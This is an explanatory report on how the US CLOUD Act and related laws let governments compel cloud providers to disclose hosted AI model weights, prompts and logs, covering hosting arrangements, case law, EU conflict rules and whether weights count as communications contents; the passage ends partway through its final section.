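# Compelled government access to AI models and data held by cloud providers: the US CLOUD Act and its counterparts

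## What a cloud provider holds when it hosts an AI model

Compelled access means that a government obtains something by serving a legally binding order on whoever holds it, rather than by stealing or buying it. Police and intelligence agencies have long used such orders to get records from telephone and email companies. Cloud companies rent out storage and computing power, and their machines now also hold AI models and the text that people type into them, which governments may try to obtain in the same way. The best-known law on compelled access to cloud data is the US CLOUD Act of 2018, under which a provider's duty to disclose data applies wherever in the world it stores that data.

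Up to three parties have a stake in a hosted model. The developer trained and owns it, the host is the cloud company whose machines store or run it, and the customer uses it. One company can fill two of these roles, as Google does when it hosts its own Gemini models. OpenAI and Anthropic, the American developers of GPT and Claude, depend heavily on other companies' clouds, and in 2026 their models spread across more of them. OpenAI's exclusive distribution deal with Microsoft expired in April, according to CNA's *OpenAI to sell its top models on Google Cloud*. A day after OpenAI and Microsoft revised their partnership, Amazon announced that it would carry OpenAI's models, according to Axios' *OpenAI to make its models available via Amazon's servers* (2026). Google followed in October. Amazon's and Google's platforms brought in 47% of Anthropic's 2025 revenue, according to the company's filing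 for a stock market listing, cited by CNA.

### The assets

Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone with a readable copy, the accompanying software and suitable chips can run the model without asking the developer. A government that obtained them could use the model without usage limits or outside logging, train away its refusals, or study it for weaknesses. *CloakLM*, a 2026 proposal for protecting weights on rented chips, stresses the commercial loss, describing weights as a training investment in executable form that a competitor could serve at negligible marginal cost.

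The file is also quite portable. A model with one trillion parameters (the individual numbers it consists of) takes up about one terabyte at one byte per parameter, which fits on an ordinary external drive. At two bytes per parameter the file doubles in size, and at half a byte it shrinks to 500 gigabytes. Copying one terabyte (8 trillion bits) over a link of 10 gigabits per second takes about 13 minutes at full speed. Developers of closed models rarely publish parameter counts, so one trillion is a round number used here to show scale.

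A fine-tuned variant is a model that someone has trained further on their own examples, such as a bank's past fraud cases. It may be a complete set of weights or a small file of adjustments that works only with the base model. Either form can reveal something about the examples, because models sometimes reproduce passages they trained on. A government would learn much more from the training data itself, which could include licensed books, scraped web pages, medical notes or internal email. The developer's selection of data is itself a trade secret.

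Prompts are what users send, including attached files, and outputs are what the model returns. For an ordinary criminal investigation, these are probably more useful than the weights, because they record what a particular person or company was asking, drafting or coding. They accumulate in logs, the records a service keeps of its own use, rather than in the model. Microsoft describes the models it serves as stateless, with no prompts or outputs stored in them. Some logs hold the full text, while others hold only account identifiers, times and billing data, which are enough to show who used a model and when. For some Gemini models, Google also writes intermediate results computed from a customer's input to disk for up to 24 hours to speed up later requests, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention*.

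Encryption keys are short pieces of data that turn scrambled files back into readable ones. A government that obtains only a key learns nothing from it, but if it also has the scrambled file, it can read the weights or the conversations. A "readable copy" is therefore one that the holder can decrypt, or one that a machine has already decrypted to use it.

### Four ways of hosting

In the simplest arrangement, a developer rents machines for its own service, as OpenAI does with some of the computing capacity that Google agreed to supply in 2025. The developer's staff install the software, load the weights and run the service. The host owns the building, the chips and usually the software that divides machines among tenants. The developer has a readable copy of the weights. Whether the host can read the weights stored on its disks depends largely on who keeps the encryption keys. While the model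 is running, though, the weights are normally held unencrypted in the memory of a machine that the host owns.

Many business customers access closed models, whose weights the developer does not publish, through the host's own catalogue. Which company runs which part of the service depends on the product.

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, offers AI models through a catalogue called Bedrock. According to AWS's *Data protection*, a developer delivers its model to AWS, which copies the developer's inference and training software into a "Model Deployment Account". Each developer has one such account in every AWS region (a cluster of data centres) where Bedrock operates. The Bedrock team owns and runs these accounts, and the developer cannot enter them, so it cannot see the logs or customers' prompts. An order served on Anthropic for a Bedrock customer's conversations would probably produce nothing,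 while AWS has the model, the software needed to run it and any text it has retained. But AWS also sells access to Claude through another service, Claude Platform on AWS, for which it lists Anthropic as the operator and both companies as processors of the data.

How a model is hosted in Microsoft's catalogue, Foundry, depends on its developer. Microsoft hosts OpenAI's models on its Azure cloud and gives OpenAI no access to customers' prompts, outputs or training data. According to *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*, Anthropic runs the Claude service, either on Azure machines or on Anthropic's infrastructure, which may be rented. With the Azure option, prompts, outputs and any content that Anthropic's safety systems flag for review stay on Azure, while classifier scores, identifiers and billing data go to Anthropic's systems elsewhere. Only some Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models have this option. Anthropic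 serves its Fable and Mythos models only from its own infrastructure, so Microsoft can sell access to them without holding their weights.

Google's equivalent is the Model Garden, part of its Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform. OpenAI's models run there on dedicated Google infrastructure behind an isolated gateway, as Mynavi News' *Google Cloud、OpenAIモデルを提供開始* (2026) reported when a preview opened to selected customers. By default, Google keeps prompts, files and responses for these models for up to 30 days, in what Google Cloud describes as Google-owned storage in the United States. In its general rules on abuse monitoring, however, Google Cloud promises storage in the region the customer selected. The rule specific to OpenAI's models is more likely to apply, but a European customer would do well to get an answer in writing. Customers can apply for zero retention. OpenAI decides whether to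 grant it, and Google carries out the decision.

How much text a cloud provider keeps depends at least as much on the model as on the provider. Google Cloud leaves prompt logging off by default for partner and open models, except those it classes as "Advanced AI". AWS's *Data retention* and *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* also give different rules for different models on Bedrock.

| Model and catalogue | Who runs it | Text kept for abuse monitoring by default | Documentation |
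|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 on Bedrock | AWS | None | AWS |
| OpenAI's closed models on Bedrock | AWS | Traffic that a classifier flags, up to 30 days | AWS |
| Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 on Bedrock | AWS | All traffic, up to 30 days | AWS |
| OpenAI's models on Foundry | Microsoft | Possibly a sample of prompts and outputs, after signs of abuse | Microsoft |
| OpenAI's flagship models on Google | Google | All prompts, files and outputs, up to 30 days | Google Cloud |
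| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Google | Google | All prompts and outputs, up to 30 days | Google Cloud |

Some of the strictest retention rules apply to the most capable models, because developers and hosts want to catch misuse. On Bedrock, Anthropic's terms make human review a condition of access to Fable 5, so AWS has to keep text that it would otherwise discard. Eligible large customers are exempt until the end of 2026. AWS does not pass this text to Anthropic, but on Google's platform customers who want Fable 5 must agree to share their text with Anthropic. Which companies hold a customer's conversations can therefore depend on the platform, even when the model is the same.

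Some developers publish their model's weights for anyone to download. AWS customers can run versions of one such model, DeepSeek-R1 from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, through Bedrock, through a separate machine-learning service or on rented machines. On a rented machine, the customer runs the software and AWS supplies the hardware; in the managed versions, AWS runs more of the software. DeepSeek is not involved in either arrangement, and AWS describes the standalone model as independent of DeepSeek's data collection. Both the customer and AWS may have a readable copy of the base weights, but an order for them would be pointless because they are already public. An order for the customer's fine-tuned variant, prompts or outputs could still yield material that is not public.

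The remaining arrangement is an isolated installation for a government, with machines in a government site or dedicated facility on a network that has no connection to the public internet. Either the government's staff or the supplier's vetted staff run the machines. Prompts and logs stay inside the installation, and the government, as the customer, needs no order to read them. The developer also places a working copy of the model's weights there, in a building it does not control. Whether the government can read the weights or only use the model depends on the contract and the technical safeguards. Standard cloud services with government certifications provide weaker separation. AWS points customers who need the US certifications FedRAMP High, IL4 or IL5 to Bedrock, but these certifications cover unclassified data and do not require a disconnected network.

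### Orders and jurisdiction

A subpoena is a written demand for records or testimony. In the United States, a prosecutor, grand jury or agency can usually issue one without a judge's prior approval, and a recipient who objects can ask a court to cancel or narrow it. "Court order" is a loose term, but for communications data it often means an order that a judge signs after the government gives specific facts showing that the records matter to an investigation. A search warrant has a higher standard. The judge must find probable cause, roughly a good reason to believe that the search will turn up evidence of a crime, and the warrant must specify what officers may search and seize. For cloud data, officers normally send the warrant to the company, and its employees copy out the data.

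A court can enforce an order against a cloud provider only if it has jurisdiction over the company, meaning the authority to bind it and to punish it if it refuses. A company's home country has that authority. Other countries usually acquire some of it when the company opens an office, sets up a subsidiary or does enough business there. Because the court's authority is over the company, a judge in Seattle can order a Seattle company to hand over a file stored in Frankfurt without any American official visiting the data centre, provided the law behind the order covers that file. Germany has authority over the data centre and the people who work in it.

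### Encryption in storage, in transit and in use

Encryption at rest scrambles files stored on disk. Microsoft applies it by default to the data that customers store in Foundry. Customers can also use a key they manage themselves, though Microsoft's own keys always provide the baseline layer. Google Cloud does not use customer-managed keys for the abuse-monitoring logs described above.

Encryption in transit protects data while it crosses a network. AWS requires a recent version of TLS, the protocol that also secures web pages. The protection ends at the machine that receives the data, which for a hosted model is usually run by the host or the developer.

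Data is harder to encrypt while it is in use, because ordinary chips cannot compute on encrypted data at useful speed. A machine must first decrypt weights and prompts in memory. Microsoft's promise to encrypt fine-tuned models at rest applies only "when not deployed for inferencing", that is, when they are not answering requests. Confidential computing tries to protect data during processing with hardware that keeps it encrypted or isolated from the machine's operator. Google planned to add confidential computing for OpenAI's models after the preview opened, according to Help Net Security's *Google opens its cloud to rival OpenAI* (2026).

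Such protection may cover one asset but not another. *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* (2026) proposes a design in which a protected virtual machine handles the steps of the computation that do not involve weights, while the weights stay on the provider's hardware. This hides a customer's prompts from the provider and the provider's weights from the customer, but it does not hide the weights from whoever controls that hardware. The design also gives no defence against a provider that departs from the protocol.

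### Two directions of exposure

American authorities may seek models and data that foreign developers and customers have placed with American hosts. Mistral, a French developer, offers models through Microsoft's Foundry. Mistral sets the licence terms and the price, while Microsoft manages the hosting infrastructure and processes the prompts and outputs. Google Cloud also offers Mistral models as a managed service. A US order for a European customer's conversations with one of these models could therefore go to Microsoft or Google, and Mistral might not be involved in the response. The hosts also have working copies of the models. Mistral publishes the weights of some of them, so a government would gain something new only by obtaining the closed ones.

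Foreign governments may also be able to reach an American developer's model when it runs in a data centre on their territory. Google sells access to Claude through an endpoint that keeps requests within the European Union, at a 10% premium over its global service, according to Anthropic's *Claude on Google Cloud*. To answer those requests, Google has to keep a working copy of the weights in an EU member state, whose authorities have power over the building and the local staff. The United States still has jurisdiction over Google and Anthropic, so both governments may be able to serve an order for the same copy.

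## How a CLOUD Act order is issued, served and contested

Until 2018, American courts disagreed about whether an order served on a US provider could reach customer data the provider stored in another country. The CLOUD Act settled this in the government's favour by adding a short section to a much older law. Prosecutors still follow the older law's procedure, and most of the objections a provider can raise also predate 2018.

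### The Microsoft Ireland case

In December 2013, a federal magistrate judge in New York issued a warrant for an email account that investigators had linked to drug trafficking. Microsoft, which ran the account, handed over the records it kept in the United States, such as the user's name and IP address. The emails themselves were in Dublin, because Microsoft usually stored email near where users said they lived. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cross-Border Data Sharing Under the CLOUD Act*, the company did not dispute that it could open those emails from computers in the United States. It refused to hand them over because it believed the Stored Communications Act did not apply abroad. That 1986 law sets the conditions under which communications and computing providers must disclose customer data.

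The government compared the warrant to a subpoena, arguing that courts had long made companies produce their records wherever they kept them, and that Microsoft could comply without doing anything outside the United States. Microsoft answered that a warrant authorises a search, and that this search would take place in Ireland. It also argued that email was more like the contents of a customer's safe deposit box than a company's own records. A bank might have to produce transaction records from a foreign branch, it said, but not the contents of a customer's box there.

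The trial court sided with the government and held Microsoft in contempt. In 2016 the Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit reversed that decision. American courts presume that a US law applies only within the country unless Congress indicates otherwise, and the judges found no such indication in the 1986 Act. One of them, Judge Lynch, agreed with the result but doubted that a company's choice of server location should decide such cases. He also doubted that the government should have unlimited power to demand anyone's communications from any provider, and he asked Congress to balance these concerns.

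At least five federal courts elsewhere reached the opposite conclusion, according to Hemmings, Srinivasan and Swire in *Defining the Scope of “Possession, Custody, or Control” for Privacy Issues*. The Second Circuit's ruling still had practical effects. In February 2018 the FBI could not get material stored outside the United States from the Gmail account of Michael Cohen, then Donald Trump's lawyer. It got a new warrant in April, after the law had changed.

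The change came in a spending bill that the president signed on 23 March 2018, less than a month after the Supreme Court heard the Microsoft case. Prosecutors obtained a new warrant for the Dublin emails under the new law, and both sides agreed that this warrant replaced the original. On 17 April the Court declared the case moot, meaning there was no longer a dispute to decide, and set aside the lower courts' rulings without deciding which side was right about the 1986 Act.

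### Which companies have to answer

A "CLOUD Act order" is, strictly speaking, a subpoena, court order or warrant that a prosecutor uses under the Stored Communications Act. The 2018 CLOUD Act determines how far it reaches.

The recipient of an order must provide one of two kinds of service. An "electronic communication service", such as email, lets its users send or receive electronic communications. A "remote computing service", such as cloud storage, offers computer storage or processing to the public over a network. In their 2019 answers to European questions about the Act, the legal scholars Swire and Daskal read the first definition broadly enough to include a company that merely gives its employees email accounts. A general-purpose cloud host will usually fit at least one definition, but it is less clear whether the definitions cover everything an AI developer stores there.

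The recipient must also be under US jurisdiction. An American headquarters is enough, but many foreign companies qualify too. A 2019 Inside Privacy article by a lawyer who had represented Microsoft in the Irish case gives the example of a German cloud provider that had to defend a lawsuit in the United States because it regularly sold to American customers through its website. AWS's *Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data (CLOUD) Act* stresses that a host based in the EU is subject to the Act if it has operations in the United States. AWS has a commercial interest in saying this, but it is correct. According to Swire and Daskal, the Act does not reach a European company that does business only in Europe.

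The law is less settled for a foreign host that sells to Americans but has no US office or subsidiary. *Inside Privacy* treats any covered provider under US jurisdiction as a possible recipient of an order. Swire and Daskal write that American courts have no mechanism for issuing a warrant to a company outside US territory. If they are right, prosecutors could have trouble getting the contents of communications from such a host even if it could be sued in an American court.

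### From application to delivery

The kind of order a prosecutor needs depends on the material. Section 2703 of title 18, printed in the U.S. Code's *Required disclosure of customer communications or records*, sets up three levels, which look like this in current practice:

| Material | Minimum order | What the government must show |
|---|---|---|
| Subscriber details: name, address, session times, network address, type and length of service, means of payment | Subpoena | Possible relevance to the investigation, for a grand jury; no prior approval by a judge |
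| Other records about a customer, but not contents | Court order under section 2703(d) | Specific facts giving reasonable grounds to believe that the records are relevant and material to a criminal investigation |
| Contents of communications | Search warrant | Probable cause that a crime has occurred and that the account holds evidence of it |

Contents are better protected in practice than the statute requires. Section 2703 still lets the government use a subpoena or a section 2703(d) order to get messages more than 180 days old, and certain contents held by a remote computing service, as long as it notifies the customer. In 2010 a federal appeals court ruled in *United States v. Warshak* that the Constitution requires a warrant for stored email. The Justice Department has since adopted a policy of getting a warrant for email and similar content in criminal investigations. State prosecutors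 can also use section 2703, which allows warrants from state courts, although AWS tells its customers that only a federal judge can authorise such a warrant.

A warrant for cloud data normally names an account, so it would be very hard to write one that demands everything a host stores for its European customers.

Before they have an order, investigators can also request that a provider preserve evidence, and the provider must then keep for 90 days the records and other evidence it already has. A second request adds another 90 days. These requests could save prompts that an AI service would otherwise delete after 30 days, if the statute covers those prompts.

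Once the company has the warrant, its employees search for the data, and the government generally pays the reasonable costs. The law protects the company from lawsuits for complying with the order.

The CLOUD Act added section 2713, which requires a provider to preserve, back up or disclose data in its "possession, custody, or control", whether the data is "within or outside of the United States". If a German engineering company keeps its files with an American host in Frankfurt, the host can no longer refuse a valid warrant on the ground that the files are in Germany. Section 2713 does not change the rest of the procedure, so the prosecutor still needs probable cause to obtain contents, and the court still needs jurisdiction over the host. It also creates no new duty to decrypt.

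### Notice and gag orders

The German company might not hear about any of this. The government does not have to notify the customer if it has a warrant or is seeking only records other than contents. It must give notice if it uses a subpoena or a section 2703(d) order to get contents, but it can delay that notice for up to 90 days at a time.

The host may warn its customer unless a court forbids it. A judge must impose such a gag order if they find reason to believe that a warning would have one of the consequences listed in section 2705 of the U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure* (2018). These include danger to a person's life or safety, flight from prosecution, destruction of evidence, intimidation of witnesses, and anything else that would seriously jeopardise an investigation or unduly delay a trial. The last category gives prosecutors broad grounds for seeking a gag order.

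Section 2705 sets no maximum length for a gag order. Microsoft sued the government over what it saw as overuse of these orders. In October 2017, the Justice Department told its prosecutors to give a clear factual basis for each order and to limit it to a year in ordinary cases. A defendant whose case goes to trial will learn about the evidence then. But if a company's employee is investigated and never charged, the company may find out only if the host tells it after the gag order expires.

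### Possession, custody, or control

The Act does not define "possession, custody, or control". American courts have interpreted the same words for decades in the rules on exchanging evidence in lawsuits, and Hemmings and colleagues expect them to apply those interpretations to the Act. Possession and custody are rarely disputed, because a company either has the data or does not. Most disputes are about whether the company that receives the order controls data held by another company.

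To decide whether the recipient of an order controls the data, some courts ask whether it has a legal right to obtain the data, while others ask whether it has the practical ability to do so. Hemmings and colleagues suggest treating legal control and day-to-day control as two scales. Complete control on either scale would usually be enough, and partial control on both might add up to enough. They illustrate this with a graph but stress that judges do not calculate percentages.

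A court would almost certainly find that an American parent controls the data of a foreign subsidiary it wholly owns, because it can tell the subsidiary what to do with that data. The German company in the example therefore gains little from signing its contract with the host's Frankfurt subsidiary instead of the American parent. Partial ownership is harder to judge. Hemmings and colleagues, drawing an analogy with US banking law, think that a 25% stake could be enough and that a stake below 5% probably would not be. They add that even 25% might be too little if a majority owner objected, which could matter for hosts that operate abroad through joint ventures.

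If a foreign company has a branch in the United States, an order served on the branch can bind the whole company, because a branch is not a separate legal person. A series of cases in the 1980s involving the Bank of Nova Scotia, a Canadian bank, illustrates this. A grand jury investigating drug crime served a subpoena on the bank's Miami branch for records kept in the Bahamas, the Cayman Islands and Antigua. The bank objected that foreign secrecy laws prohibited disclosure. The trial court held it in contempt, and the appeals court upheld the subpoena.

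An American subsidiary of a foreign parent has a better argument, since a subsidiary cannot normally give its parent orders. Courts look at how the two companies work together. In 2007 a federal court in Missouri ordered an American subsidiary to produce documents held by its German parent, because the two shared managers and the subsidiary had obtained documents on request before. In 2006 a court in Connecticut refused a similar demand, partly because the American company neither needed the foreign parent's documents nor routinely received them. The Justice Department maintains that the analysis is the same regardless of corporate structure. Hemmings and colleagues disagree, and decisions like these support them.

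The reach of an order against a European host's small US sales subsidiary would probably depend on whether the subsidiary's staff can access customers' data in their normal work. Prosecutors may also be able to compel the European parent directly. In 1983 the Second Circuit upheld a subpoena addressed to Marc Rich, a Swiss commodities company, and served on its New York subsidiary. The court found that the Swiss company itself was under US jurisdiction because part of the alleged tax conspiracy had taken place in the United States.

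Contracts often describe a cloud host as a "processor" that handles data on the customer's instructions. That term comes from European privacy law and does not determine whether the host controls the data under American law. In a 2019 case, the court found that a contractor had possession and custody of a database it ran for the State of Alaska, even though the state objected to its disclosure. Hemmings and colleagues think a court would be much less likely to find control where a company has a contractual right to enter someone else's database but has never used it. A host arguing that it lacks control therefore needs to show how its systems and staff work in practice, not only what the contract says.

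### How a provider can resist

A provider can start by asking the prosecutor to get the data from the customer instead. In 2017 the Justice Department's computer crime section advised prosecutors to seek a company's data from the company itself rather than its cloud host, unless special circumstances apply. AWS promises to make every reasonable effort to redirect requests to the customer. This is much better for the customer, whose own lawyers can then check the request, contest its scope and claim legal privilege over files that the host might not recognise as privileged.

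The guidance helps businesses and other organisations, but not people with individual accounts. If the managers of the German company were the suspects, a prosecutor could reasonably treat that as a special circumstance, since a request would warn them. Because the guidance is internal advice to federal prosecutors, a provider probably could not get a court to enforce it.

Since May 2023, federal prosecutors who know that evidence is abroad have needed approval from the Justice Department's Office of International Affairs before seeking an order against a provider in the United States. The office considers the other country's laws and helps choose between a direct order and a request to that country's government. The location of data therefore still matters to the department, even though section 2713 no longer lets a provider rely on it.

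If the prosecutor goes ahead, the provider can file a motion to quash, which asks the court to cancel the order. Without relying on foreign law, the provider can argue that the order is not legally authorised, that it is too burdensome or that the material is privileged.

The CLOUD Act created a new motion, in section 2703(h), for conflicts with foreign law. The provider has 14 days to file it, unless the government or the court allows more time. The provider must reasonably believe that the customer is not a "United States person" and does not live in the United States, and that disclosure would create a material risk of breaking the law of a "qualifying foreign government".

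Most governments don't meet the last condition, which requires an executive agreement with the United States in force under the CLOUD Act and domestic laws that give providers similar opportunities to object. The United Kingdom and Australia have such agreements, which let each side's authorities send orders directly to the other side's providers. The host in Frankfurt could use the motion for a conflict with German law only if Germany also had such an agreement. The motion also covers only orders for contents, not orders for subscriber details or other records.

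Even if a provider meets all these conditions, the court can cancel or change the order only if it finds that disclosure would actually violate the foreign law and that "the interests of justice" favour doing so. It weighs factors such as the importance of the evidence, the penalties the provider would face abroad, the customer's ties to the United States and whether investigators could get the material in a less harmful way. While the motion is pending, the provider normally has to preserve the data but does not have to hand it over. Even under a gag order, it may also tell the foreign government about the disclosure order if the customer is a national or resident of that country.

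Swire and Daskal explain that, to get an executive agreement, a country must remove any legal restrictions that would stop providers from answering valid American orders. This makes the design of the statutory motion odd, because it is available mainly for countries whose laws should already have stopped conflicting with those orders.

For all other countries, the provider has to rely on comity, the doctrine under which a court weighs another country's laws and interests before enforcing an order that conflicts with them. The CLOUD Act expressly leaves this older doctrine unchanged. Courts consider many of the same factors as under the new motion, but the Congressional Research Service notes that a provider will generally succeed only if it has tried in good faith to avoid the conflict and is still likely to face severe penalties abroad. Section 2703(h)'s pause on disclosure does not apply,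 so the provider would have to ask the court for one.

In 2019, Inside Privacy described challenges based on conflicts with foreign law as "uncommon and rarely successful", and expected more of them as prosecutors sought more data from abroad. In the Bank of Nova Scotia litigation, the appeals court weighed the foreign secrecy laws but gave more weight to the American interest in tracing drug money. A better precedent for cloud hosts is a 1987 decision in which a federal appeals court in Washington spared a bank from contempt. Nobody had accused the bank of wrongdoing, and it had tried in good faith to comply. Many hosts could make the same argument, and keeping records of every attempt to resolve the conflict would help them support it.

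### When European law forbids disclosure

Two European Union laws are meant to make this conflict real for providers. Under Article 48 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which covers personal data, EU authorities may recognise or enforce a foreign court's order only if it rests on an international agreement, such as a mutual legal assistance treaty. Prosecutors who use such a treaty ask the other country's government to collect the evidence under its own law. A presidential review group found in 2013 that requests to the United States took about ten months on average, and that some American requests to other countries took considerably longer.

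Article 48 is not a complete ban, however, because the GDPR also permits some transfers on other grounds, as the European Commission explained in a brief to the Supreme Court in the Microsoft case. One ground is an important public interest under EU or national law, and the Commission noted that both recognise the importance of fighting serious crime. Another is a compelling legitimate interest of the company that controls the data, which might include its interest in avoiding legal action abroad. This second ground covers only occasional transfers that affect a limited number of people, and the company has to inform the data protection authority. The Commission added that courts would interpret the exceptions strictly.

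The EU Data Act, most of which has applied since September 2025, extends the protection to non-personal data, which could include a company's product designs or source code. Article 32 requires cloud providers to take all adequate technical, organisational and legal measures to prevent foreign governments from getting non-personal data held in the EU where this would conflict with EU or national law. As under the GDPR, an international agreement is the normal route. If there is none, the article allows disclosure only if the foreign legal system requires the order to be reasoned, proportionate and specific. A court there must also be able to review the provider's objection and take account of interests that EU law protects.

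An American search warrant for one named account might well pass this test, because a judge has approved it on stated facts, the host can challenge it, and the court can consider European interests under comity. A subpoena for a broad set of business records would be harder to defend. Article 32 also requires the host to tell its customer before complying, except when a law enforcement request requires secrecy, and only for as long as it does. An American gag order could fall within that exception, at least for a while.

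A host that loses its motion can therefore face penalties in both the United States and Europe. An American court can hold it in contempt and fine it until it complies, but if it does comply, a European data protection authority can fine it up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for an unlawful transfer of personal data. EU member states set the penalties under the Data Act. The American rule that shields providers from lawsuits over their compliance would not bind a German court.

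A provider's arguments in a US court can also conflict with its later defence in Europe. To win on comity in New York, it has to show that European law prohibits the disclosure and that the penalties are likely to be severe. If it loses and hands over the data, its best defence in Europe is that one of the exceptions applied. An American prosecutor can cite the same exceptions from the start to argue that there is no conflict between the laws.

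In most cases the American order will probably prevail. The court that issued it is already supervising the dispute and can punish the host within weeks. A European regulator would first have to learn about the disclosure, and the gag order may stop the customer from finding out and complaining. Articles 48 and 32 probably have more influence before an order is issued, because they give the host a reason to limit its access to the data and the Justice Department a reason to ask the German government for the data instead.

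### What providers have disclosed

AWS reports that it has not given the US government any enterprise or government customer's content stored outside the United States since it began publishing this figure in 2020. One passage on its page dates the statement to June 2025. This is evidence against the idea that American authorities routinely take European companies' files from AWS, although the claim is the company's own and is narrowly worded.

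It covers only content, so AWS could have disclosed account names, payment details or records of when a customer used a service. It excludes individual consumers, disclosures to other governments, and content stored in the United States, which may include material that a foreign customer did not realise was there. For example, when a customer uses OpenAI's models through Google's cloud platform rather than directly from OpenAI, Google by default keeps the abuse-monitoring logs in the United States. Under AWS's definition, a European company's prompts in those logs would not count as content stored abroad.

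The figure also does not show how often the American government asked. AWS disclosed nothing if it redirected a request to the customer, who then handed over the files, or if the files were encrypted with a key that AWS could not use. AWS credits both legal protections and technical controls for its record, but a total of zero does not show how much each contributed. The legal protections depend partly on Justice Department policies, which a future administration could change without going to Congress.

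AWS's zero also can't be treated as a figure for the whole industry. Microsoft, which publishes reports on law enforcement requests twice a year, runs a large consumer email service alongside its cloud, so investigators have more reason to approach it about individuals. For a fair comparison, both companies would need to report US orders for content stored abroad, separated into consumer and enterprise accounts, and include redirected and rejected requests.

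### Clarification or expansion

The Justice Department maintains that the CLOUD Act only confirmed existing law. Hemmings and colleagues largely agree, as do Swire and Daskal, who think the government would probably have won the Microsoft case. Swire co-wrote both works, so these opinions are not fully independent. The subpoena cases from the 1980s also support this reading, as do the courts that rejected the Second Circuit's view while the Microsoft case was pending.

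The Congressional Research Service, by contrast, describes the Act as "expressly expanding" the government's power. That is hard to dispute within the Second Circuit, where a warrant served in early 2018 could not reach emails stored in Dublin but one served that April could. Congress also wrote in the Act that investigators' lack of access to data stored abroad was impeding their work, which suggests that they had not clearly had that power before.

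Under the CLOUD Act, the US government has to serve an order on a company, and it needs a judge's approval and probable cause to get contents. Sophie in 't Veld, then a member of the European Parliament, was therefore wrong to write in 2019 that the Act gave Americans "direct access to European databases". French officials have called the Act harmful to their country's digital sovereignty, and some French companies fear that it could be used for economic espionage. The Act covers only criminal investigations, but intelligence agencies have separate powers, so examining this law alone cannot resolve the concern about espionage.

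The critics are right about data residency, the practice of keeping data in a particular country so that the country's law will protect it. Storing data abroad is no longer a defence by itself when an American host has access to the data. It makes little difference to a customer in Frankfurt whether Congress took that defence away in 2018 or most American courts had never accepted it. The Act also did little to strike the balance Judge Lynch had asked for, since it gives foreign customers special treatment only if their government has signed an agreement.

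Storing data in Europe can still help modestly, because it triggers the Justice Department's approval process for evidence held abroad and strengthens the host's argument that disclosure would break European law. But it matters more to the German company who can open its files, and whether an American court has power over any of those people or companies.

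## Whether the Act reaches model weights, prompts and logs

Many writers on digital sovereignty treat the CLOUD Act as a power to collect anything an American company stores. Longterm Wiki's *US Government Authority Over Commercial AI Infrastructure*, an online reference page, applies this to AI and claims that weights in European data centres "remain subject to US legal process". It cites a Microsoft France executive, who told the French Senate under oath in June 2025 that he could not guarantee that French data was safe from seizure by US authorities. His statement is good evidence about customers' data, but he was not talking about weights.

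Section 2713, the part of the CLOUD Act that applies worldwide, requires a provider to disclose only the contents of communications and any "record or other information pertaining to a customer or subscriber". It does not cover the provider's own payroll, source code or AI models, which prosecutors can demand under other laws with different standards and a different reach abroad. Whether the Act covers a file of model weights therefore depends on whose file it is and why the provider has it.

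### The definitions

Under the U.S. Code's *Definitions*, an electronic communication is "any transfer of signs, signals, writing, images, sounds, data, or intelligence of any nature" by wire, radio or similar means, with few exceptions, such as tone-only pagers and tracking devices. "Contents" means "any information concerning the substance, purport, or meaning of that communication". Spoken conversations with a chatbot may be "wire communications", a category for the human voice, but section 2703 treats wire and electronic communications alike.

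Information about a customer other than the contents of communications is a record. Before 1986, the definition of contents also included the identity of the parties and the existence of the communication. Congress deleted those words, and the U.S. Department of Justice's archived *Definition—"Contents"* stresses that neither now counts as contents.

For files in cloud storage, the most important category is the remote computing service, which offers the public "computer storage or processing services" under the U.S. Code's *Definitions for chapter* (2011). Section 2703(b) of the U.S. Code then limits which contents the government can demand from such a service:

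- The provider must hold them on behalf of a customer.
- The customer must have sent them electronically, or the provider's computers must have created them by processing what the customer sent.
- The provider must hold them solely to give that customer storage or processing, without permission to access them in order to provide other services.

A separate rule covers contents that an electronic communication service holds in "electronic storage", which means temporary copies made during transmission and backup copies. A weight file that sits in a storage account for months does not clearly fit either category, so section 2703(b) is the more natural rule for weights.

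Judges have had little opportunity to apply any of this to AI. Pfefferkorn (2026) wrote in March, in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, that AI tools had become hugely popular before courts could test the definitions on them. She discussed chatbots but not weights, whose classification has to be inferred from the Act's text.

### A weight file in rented storage

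Suppose a French developer trains a model and uploads the weights to storage in Frankfurt that it rents from an American host. The upload is a transfer of data by wire, and the host keeps the file only because the developer pays it to. The file therefore seems to meet all three conditions.

A file of a trillion numbers may count as a communication even when the developer is sending it to itself. *Installing a Content Patch in the Stored Communications Act* (Pell and Salgado, 2026) proposes changes to the law. Both Pell and Salgado are former federal prosecutors, and Salgado spent 13 years as Google's director of law enforcement and information security. In a passage reproduced in Stanford course slides, they argue that a communication needs no second party and that "a user uploading data for their own use qualifies". Their example is a prompt, but the reasoning applies equally well to a weight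 file.

The history of the Act also supports this reading. In its report on the bill, the U.S. Senate (1986) worried about businesses whose information was held by an outside computer operator. It wrote that this arrangement should not change their "privacy or proprietary interest" in the information, but recognised that the Constitution might not protect information held this way. The developer of a closed model has a very strong proprietary interest in its weights.

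If the developer instead trained the model on the host's machines, it never uploaded a weight file. The condition about processing probably covers this case, since the host's computers created the weights from training data that the developer sent. It probably also covers a variant that a customer fine-tunes in the host's service. But weights that reached the host on a physical drive would be a poor fit, because nobody transmitted them electronically.

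If a court rejected this analysis and decided that weights have no "substance, purport, or meaning", prosecutors would argue that the file was "other information pertaining to" a customer, which they can get with a section 2703(d) order instead of a warrant. A developer is therefore probably better off if its weights count as contents, even though that puts them clearly within the CLOUD Act.

Prosecutors also might not need a warrant. The Act allows lesser orders for some contents, and the Justice Department's warrant policy was written for email, which is not much like a weight file. An American developer could argue that the Fourth Amendment, which prohibits unreasonable searches, requires a warrant anyway. The French developer would have a harder time making that argument, because the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Verdugo-Urquidez* (1990) that the amendment did not protect a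 foreigner's property abroad when he had no significant voluntary connection to the United States.

### A weight file in the host's catalogue

Now suppose the French developer licenses the model to the host, which sells access to it through its catalogue. The developer is then the host's supplier rather than its customer. The host uses the weights to serve its own customers, so it does not hold them solely to provide the developer with storage or processing.

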